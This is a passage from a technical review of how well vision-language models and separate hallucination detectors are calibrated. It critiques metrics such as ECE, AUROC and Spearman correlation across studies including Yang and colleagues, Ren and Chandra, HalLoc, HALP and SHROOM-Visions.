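With eight wrong answers, the AUROC of a useless signal would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so 0.95 is very unlikely to be chance. The intervals in the first three rows also do not overlap, though this is not in the preprint. These conditions share the same 100 photographs, so they are not independent confirmations, but the evidence supports the claim reasonably well for moderate damage.

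On the darkest photographs, however, stated confidence did at least as well as token probability, and only the interval for stated confidence excludes 0.5.

Token probability is also poorly calibrated, despite its good ranking. Its average fell by less than 0.06 between the undamaged and the darkest photographs, and its ECE on the darkest was 0.606, nearly as high as that of stated confidence. Ferdous therefore recommends checking image quality before giving the image to the model.

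Ferdous's other model, SmolVLM, gives weaker support for using token probabilities. With strong glare it made 26 mistakes, and the AUROC was 0.67. On the darkest photographs its accuracy was 0.42 and its average token probability was 0.84, so its ECE must have been at least 0.42. Its stated confidence could not be tested because it gave a number in only one of 15 attempts.

### Does confidence depend on the model's reasoning?

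A model may write "wait, let me recheck" several times, reach a wrong answer, and still state a confidence of 9 out of 10. Yang and colleagues tested how much stated confidence depends on the text before it. They compared Qwen3-VL models with the versions that Xiao and colleagues trained, including the 8B version with an average ECE of 0.081 on ten benchmarks.

They first replaced parts of the model's response with alternatives from another model. They then measured how much each replacement changed the probabilities the model gave to the confidence scores from 0 to 10, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. The table shows how often the divergence was no more than 0.1 across four sets of maths questions.

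| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | After calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The first two rows are less damaging than they look, because Yang and colleagues asked for alternative descriptions consistent with the image and alternative reasoning that led to the same answer. If the replacement is as good as the original, confidence should stay the same.

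A later experiment avoids this problem by planting errors. Yang and colleagues took about 18,300 correct responses and made versions with one mistake each: a false detail in the description (such as a wrong colour or number), a faulty step in the reasoning, or a wrong answer. They also measured how much confidence fell when they blocked the model's attention to its own description and reasoning while it generated its confidence score.

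| | Qwen3-VL-4B | 4B after training | Qwen3-VL-8B | 8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.432 | 0.116 | 0.402 | 0.081 |
| AUROC | 0.537 | 0.764 | 0.561 | 0.768 |
| Fall in confidence after a planted error | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.084 | 0.065 |
| Fall in confidence with reasoning hidden | 0.043 | −0.012 | 0.079 | −0.018 |

A planted error lowered confidence by only 5 to 8 percentage points on average. False details in the description had the smallest effect of the three kinds of error, and this result is the most relevant to hallucination detection because such details are the closest to hallucinations. The errors were small, typically changing fewer than 2% of the words, but another 8B model, shown both versions side by side, picked out the faulty one in 72% to 76% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

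Calibration training did not make the models more sensitive to planted errors. It may have made them less sensitive, but this is uncertain because the 95% intervals for the trained and untrained models overlap at both sizes.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues expected confidence to fall steadily as they hid more of the reasoning. Confidence fell a little at first but rose again when they hid all the reasoning. The trained models were slightly more confident on average with the reasoning hidden than with it visible, though for the 4B model the difference could be due to chance.

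Hiding a well-calibrated model's reasoning would not necessarily lower its average confidence, however. Suppose the model gets 80 of 100 questions right. With its reasoning visible, it might state 0.95 for two thirds of the answers and 0.50 for the rest, an average of 0.80. Without the reasoning, it could no longer separate these groups and should state 0.80 for every answer, which leaves the average unchanged. A better test would be whether hiding the reasoning makes confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

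Yang and colleagues also looked at the model's expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "I made a mistake". These appeared in 22.5% of responses from Qwen3-VL-4B and 57.2% of those from its trained version. The researchers measured confidence just before each expression and again after the sentence that contained it. Confidence should fall after an expression of doubt, but it did not do so consistently in either model. It changed by no more than 2 percentage points in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the trained one.

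These findings are compatible with a low ECE, because calibration describes groups of answers. A model can be calibrated by stating its usual success rate for each type of question, even if its confidence doesn't depend on its reasoning at all. Its confidence need not change in response to a particular mistake, and Yang and colleagues describe the usual measures as population-level. The trained models' AUROC of about 0.77 shows that their confidence contains information about which answers are right, though this information may come more from the question and the image than from the written reasoning.

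But a model that relies on typical success rates is likely to be miscalibrated when those rates change. Yang and colleagues also tested the models on samples from MM-Vet and GQA, which contain more general questions about images. The trained 4B model had an ECE of 0.352 on MM-Vet and 0.223 on GQA, slightly worse than the untrained model's 0.317 and 0.200. The trained 8B model did better than its untrained version, but its ECE was still 0.344 on MM-Vet and 0.246 on GQA, three to four times its average on the ten benchmarks.

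The experiments cover a narrow range of models and tasks. All but one of the models belong to the Qwen3-VL family, and the exception, InternVL3.5-8B, is built on a Qwen3 language model. Seven of the ten main benchmarks consist of mathematical or logical problems, where much of the text is calculation. Confidence might depend more on the written description in a task such as captioning, where the description is the answer.

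## How well calibrated are separate hallucination detectors?

Developers who can't rely on a model's stated confidence can train a separate detector to predict its mistakes. Such detectors often rank answers well, but few studies have checked whether their probabilities match actual error rates. The clearest calibration results come from multiple-choice questions about videos and cover wrong answers in general, not just hallucinations. For detectors trained specifically on hallucinations, the usual scores mostly measure how well they distinguish hallucinations from accurate output.

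### Wrong answers about videos

In *Target-Checked Reliability Score Refinement for Video Question Answering*, Ren and Chandra (2026) tried to predict which answers from three open models were wrong. Each model answered every question four times, once each with the video frames sampled evenly, at slightly shifted times, more densely, and in reverse order. The baseline was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. The detector was a logistic regression that used this probability, how it changed across the four versions, and how far the other two models agreed with the answer.

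Ren and Chandra trained the detector on half of the videos in each benchmark and tested it on the other half. The detector replaced a model's own probability only if it clearly ranked answers better on the training videos. It met this condition for all three models on HERBench, which has long videos, but not for InternVL3.5 on the Perception Test, which has short ones. The table shows averages over the three models.

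| | HERBench: AUROC | ECE | Brier | Perception Test: AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 0.716 | 0.185 | 0.259 | 0.767 | 0.129 | 0.205 |
| Own probability, refitted | 0.717 | 0.049 | 0.212 | 0.767 | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Detector, used for every model | 0.799 | 0.047 | 0.180 | 0.845 | 0.121 | 0.166 |
| Detector, used only where it passed | 0.799 | 0.047 | 0.180 | 0.844 | 0.074 | 0.154 |

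On HERBench, nearly all of the fall in ECE came from recalibration. Refitting each model's own confidence cut the ECE from 0.185 to 0.049 without improving the ranking. Adding the other models' answers and the altered videos hardly changed the ECE, but it raised the AUROC and lowered the Brier score from 0.212 to 0.180. Recalibration accounted for about 60% of the total improvement in the Brier score, and better separation of right and wrong answers accounted for the rest.

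A detector can have a low ECE and still barely separate hallucinated responses from correct ones. In *HalluScan* (2026), a text-only study of 600 responses, the method with the best ECE, 0.083, had an AUROC of 0.527. If half of the responses were hallucinated, the AUROC of a score unrelated to hallucination would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.024, so chance could easily explain 0.527.

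The HERBench test has 963 questions, and Ren and Chandra used 15 bins. If the bins were equally full, a perfectly calibrated detector with the same Brier score would have an ECE of about 0.04 by chance, so the detector's ECE of 0.047 is no evidence of miscalibration. But it is only weak evidence of calibration, because the questions come from only 34 videos. With 28 questions per video, even a correlation of 0.1 between errors on the same video would make the 963 questions only as informative as about 260 independent ones. The fall of 0.138 is still far too large to be due to chance.

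On the Perception Test, with 911 questions from 250 videos, the ECE expected by chance is again about 0.04. The detector's ECE of 0.074 is well above this, probably because Ren and Chandra gave right and wrong answers equal total weight in training, as if each model were right half the time. This was nearly true on HERBench, where accuracy was 46% to 48%, but accuracy on the Perception Test was 62% to 73%. For InternVL3.5, which was right 73% of the time, equal weighting divides the odds of a right answer by 2.7, so a true probability of 0.73 becomes 0.50.

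The check measured only ranking, but rejecting InternVL3.5's detector also prevented a large calibration error. Using the detector for all three models would have given an average ECE of 0.121. Refitting the models' own confidence with the same weights raised the ECE on this benchmark from 0.129 to 0.145. Shifting the log-odds by a constant estimated from the training videos would probably correct most of the error in both cases.

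Ren and Chandra give confidence intervals only for the improvement in ranking. They measured ranking with the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the average error rate as one accepts more answers, starting with the most trusted. The area fell by 16.6% on HERBench (95% interval 12.1% to 22.6%) and by 18.9% on the Perception Test (15.4% to 22.1%). They resampled whole videos, so the intervals account for similarities between questions about the same video. The fall in ECE on the Perception Test, from 0.129 to 0.074, is also probably real, because with 911 questions the standard error of one model's ECE is only about 0.015. An interval for this fall, computed from the same resampled videos, would test it more directly.

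Agreement between models is a poor guide to hallucination when the models guess from general knowledge. Ren and Chandra built a separate set of two-option questions, some about clips that contradict what people would expect to happen. On 178 questions about such clips, all three models gave the same answer 65% of the time, and 85% of these unanimous answers were wrong (95% interval 79% to 92%). When the evidence was clearly visible and the clip was not made to contradict expectations, 31% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A detector trained on ordinary videos to treat agreement as a sign of correctness would therefore greatly underestimate the probability that these shared guesses are wrong.

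### HalLoc: calibration errors split by outcome

*HalLoc* reports much lower calibration errors for its detectors than for the token probabilities of the model InternVL. The detectors give each token four hallucination probabilities, one each for invented objects, wrong attributes, wrong relationships and wrong scenes. To make the training and test data, the researchers had GPT-4 insert errors into correct answers, instructions and captions about photographs.

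But they computed the error separately for hallucinated and sound tokens and then averaged the two. This does not measure calibration. Among hallucinated tokens, the observed hallucination rate is 1 in every bin, so the ECE is one minus the mean prediction. Among sound tokens, the observed rate is always 0, so the ECE is the mean prediction. The average of the two is

(1 − m₁ + m₀)/2,

where m₁ is the mean prediction for hallucinated tokens and m₀ is the mean prediction for sound ones. The result depends only on how far apart these two means are, which makes it a measure of discrimination.

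A calibrated predictor can get a very bad score this way. If it gives every token the base rate, m₁ and m₀ are equal and its score is 0.5. Suppose the five probabilities in the 200-answer example were exactly right, so that 31 answers were hallucinated. The mean prediction would be 0.33 for hallucinated answers and 0.12 for sound ones, so the "calibration errors" would be 0.67 and 0.12, which average 0.40.

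The table shows the *HalLoc* results on captions for the detector that takes the caption as input and processes the image with its own vision encoder.

| | Hallucinated tokens | Sound tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, all types | 0.465 | 0.649 | 0.557 |
| InternVL after temperature scaling | 0.165 | 0.316 | 0.241 |
| Detector, objects | 0.216 | 0.001 | 0.109 |
| Detector, attributes | 0.313 | 0.001 | 0.157 |
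| Detector, relationships | 0.213 | 0.002 | 0.108 |
| Detector, scenes | 0.220 | 0.000 | 0.110 |

The comparison between InternVL and the detector has two further problems. InternVL's figures cover all types of hallucination together, while the detector's cover one type at a time. The two sets of figures may also have been calculated differently. When the gap between confidence and accuracy has the same sign in every bin, equal-width and equal-count bins must give the same calibration error. They nearly do for most of the detector's figures, but for InternVL's sound tokens they give 0.649 and 0.466.

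The split figures do allow a rough check of the detector's calibration, because the base rates are known. When the data consist of short answers to questions, about 28% of the tokens are object hallucinations. The detector's errors there were 0.310 for hallucinated tokens and 0.054 for sound ones, so its mean predictions were 0.690 and 0.054. Its overall mean prediction was

0.28 × 0.690 + 0.72 × 0.054 = 0.23,

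which is 5 percentage points below the actual rate. A second version of the detector, which also used InternVL's internal representations, had a mean prediction of 0.38, or 10 points too high. The ordinary ECE can't be smaller than these differences, so it must be at least 0.05 for the first detector and 0.10 for the second. The whole test set has 15,154 samples, so chance cannot explain errors of this size. The second detector was slightly better at finding object hallucinations, with an F1 score of 0.71 compared with 0.69.

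Only about 1% of caption tokens are object hallucinations. The ECE can't be larger than the average absolute difference between prediction and outcome, which is about 0.004 based on the split figures. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting 0 would give an ECE of only 0.01.

The *HalLoc* detectors are better than token probabilities at finding the inserted errors in longer texts. On captions, the detector's F1 score for all error types together was 0.71, compared with 0.17 for token probabilities from LLaVA. On short answers both scored 0.95, but a rule that flagged every word would score the same, because 91% of the words were hallucinated. The comparison favours the detector because it was trained on errors that GPT-4 had inserted in the same way, while LLaVA's probabilities were for text that LLaVA had not written. The results may not carry over to errors that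 a model makes on its own.

To test whether the hallucination probability rises when the image is harder to read, researchers added noise to the parts of the image that showed correctly described objects. The average probability rose only from 19.7% to 20.0% with mild noise and to 20.8% with strong noise. Either the objects were still recognisable or the detector relied mostly on the text.

### HALP: predictions before the model answers

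Kogilathota and colleagues tried to predict hallucinations before a model begins its answer. Their probes are small neural networks that take the model's internal state as input after it has processed the image and the question. Each probe outputs a score from 0 to 1 that predicts whether GPT-4 will judge the answer to be hallucinated. The probes therefore predict GPT-4's labels, including the mistaken ones.

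Probes that read the model's state at the end of the question had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 for seven of the eight models, on about 2,000 held-out questions. This is strong discrimination, but part of it may come from recognising kinds of question that the models often get wrong. Averaged over the models, the AUROC was 0.87 for all questions together but ranged from 0.46 to 0.86 within single subject areas. The lowest figure was for questions about time and video, and it is consistent with chance because only about 34 of these were in the held-out data.

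Kogilathota and colleagues did not report an ECE or a Brier score. They did report the threshold at which each probe had its best F1 score, and this gives a hint about calibration. The F1 score is

F1 = 2 × hallucinations caught / (answers flagged + all hallucinations).

F1 is twice the number of hallucinated answers flagged, divided by the sum of all flagged answers and all hallucinated answers. Lowering the threshold flags more answers. If a share r of these extra answers is hallucinated, each one adds an average of 2r to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. This can raise F1 only if r is more than half of the resulting F1.

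The probe for Molmo-7B had its best F1 score, 0.647, at a threshold of 0.1, with thresholds tested in steps of 0.1. Flagging the answers that scored between 0.1 and 0.2 must therefore have raised the F1 score, which means at least 32% of them (half the F1 score) were hallucinated. The same reasoning gives at least 28% for Llama-3.2-11B. Both probes seem to underestimate the probability of hallucination in this range. However, the number of answers in the range is unknown, and if it is only 20 or 30, the difference could be due to chance.

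The low thresholds still matter in practice, because someone who read the scores as probabilities and refused only questions with a score above 0.5 would miss hallucinations that a lower threshold would catch. At a threshold of 0.1, Molmo's probe caught 80% of the hallucinations, and 54% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated.

### SHROOM-Visions: rank correlation is not calibration

SHROOM-Visions received 623 submissions from 27 teams in 2026, which makes it the largest comparison of detectors covered here. It had between 1,201 and 1,254 test responses in each of four languages. The target for each character's probability was the share of annotators who had marked that character.

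The main correlation score in the task organised by Vázquez and colleagues is a Spearman correlation, which, like the AUROC, depends only on the order of the values. Halving or squaring all the probabilities therefore does not change it, although the organisers say that it rewards well-calibrated confidence.

| Annotators who marked the character | Characters | Target | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
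| None | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of three | 15 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Two of three | 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| All three | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |

Both systems have a correlation of 1, but system A has an ECE of 0 and system B has an ECE of 0.16. System B gives a probability of 3% to characters that every annotator marked. The organisers calculated the correlation separately for each response and then averaged the results. A system can therefore use a different scale for each response, so that 0.9 in one means the same as 0.1 in another, without lowering its correlation score.

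The score is higher when a system gives higher probabilities to characters that more annotators marked. It therefore usefully measures discrimination within a response, but it does not show whether a probability of 0.3 corresponds to an observed rate of 30%.

Intersection over union, another of the task's scores, can penalise calibrated predictions. It is the number of characters that both the detector and the annotators marked, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. Any probability above zero counts as a mark. Suppose the annotators marked 20 of a response's 100 characters, and a detector gives every character a probability above zero, but only 0.02 to each of the 80 that the annotators left unmarked. The detector scores 0.20 because it counts as having marked all 100. If it rounded the 0.02 probabilities down to zero, it could score 1.

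The correlation score has a similar problem with responses in which annotators marked nothing. A system gets 1 for such a response if all its probabilities are zero, and 0 otherwise. A baseline that never marked anything therefore scored 0.155 in English and 0.255 in Chinese, compared with 0.554 and 0.608 for the best systems.

These rules may have encouraged teams to predict zero too often. Depending on the language, the systems marked nothing in 31% to 46% of responses, while annotators marked nothing in 16% to 26%. Even with the figures most favourable to the systems, about a sixth of their blank predictions were for responses that at least one annotator had marked. In those cases, the systems gave every character a probability of zero, including the marked ones.

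### How stable are the rankings?

The official ranking used a version of the correlation score that also requires systems to identify the right type of hallucination. TÜRKSAT came first in English with 0.433. The team first combined the judgments of several multimodal models, and later trained smaller classifiers to reproduce those judgments. When Vázquez and colleagues resampled the test set, the 95% interval for TÜRKSAT's rank ran from 1 to 10. They conclude that small differences between teams are not reliable.

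The conclusion is sensible, but the intervals look too wide. The baseline that marks nothing scores either 0 or 1 on each response. With 1,201 responses and an average of 0.155, its standard error should be about 0.010, which gives an interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.18. The published interval is 0.03 to 0.30, about as wide as 28 responses would give. The baseline's interval for intersection over union is different, at 0.07 to 0.25, although its results should be identical on both scores.

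If other teams' intervals are too wide for the same reason, the ranks are more stable than they appear. The tenth-place team scored 0.324, 0.109 below TÜRKSAT. If scores for single responses have a standard deviation of about 0.5 and the same responses tend to be hard for any two teams, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of at most about 0.02. TÜRKSAT would then be very unlikely to fall to tenth, but its lead of 0.008 over the second-place team, vroom-vroom, would still be far too small to show that it is better.

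The choice of responses can also change the order of the teams. When teams were ranked by the official score, their rankings on randomly chosen model outputs and on errors written by people had a correlation of 0.68 in English and 0.58 in Chinese. The ranking on the random outputs matters most for developers because those outputs are closest to ordinary use.

None of these rankings can show which detector is best calibrated. The team SIT described its system, SpanCalib-VLM, as calibrated, and it came 20th in English. WINNAR749, which trained on what it called calibrated targets, got the same scores as the baseline that marks nothing. Either system's probabilities could be better or worse than its rank suggests.

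The organisers could check this without new data, since they already have a probability and a share of votes for every character. The average squared difference between the two would be a good first score because, unlike the correlation, it gets worse when a system shrinks all its probabilities. If teams also submitted a probability that each response contains any marked hallucination, the organisers could test whether those probabilities are calibrated. On the smallest subset, 352 randomly chosen Chinese responses, a perfectly calibrated system would have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance, assuming ten bins and an outcome variance of 0.16, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between teams would mean little.
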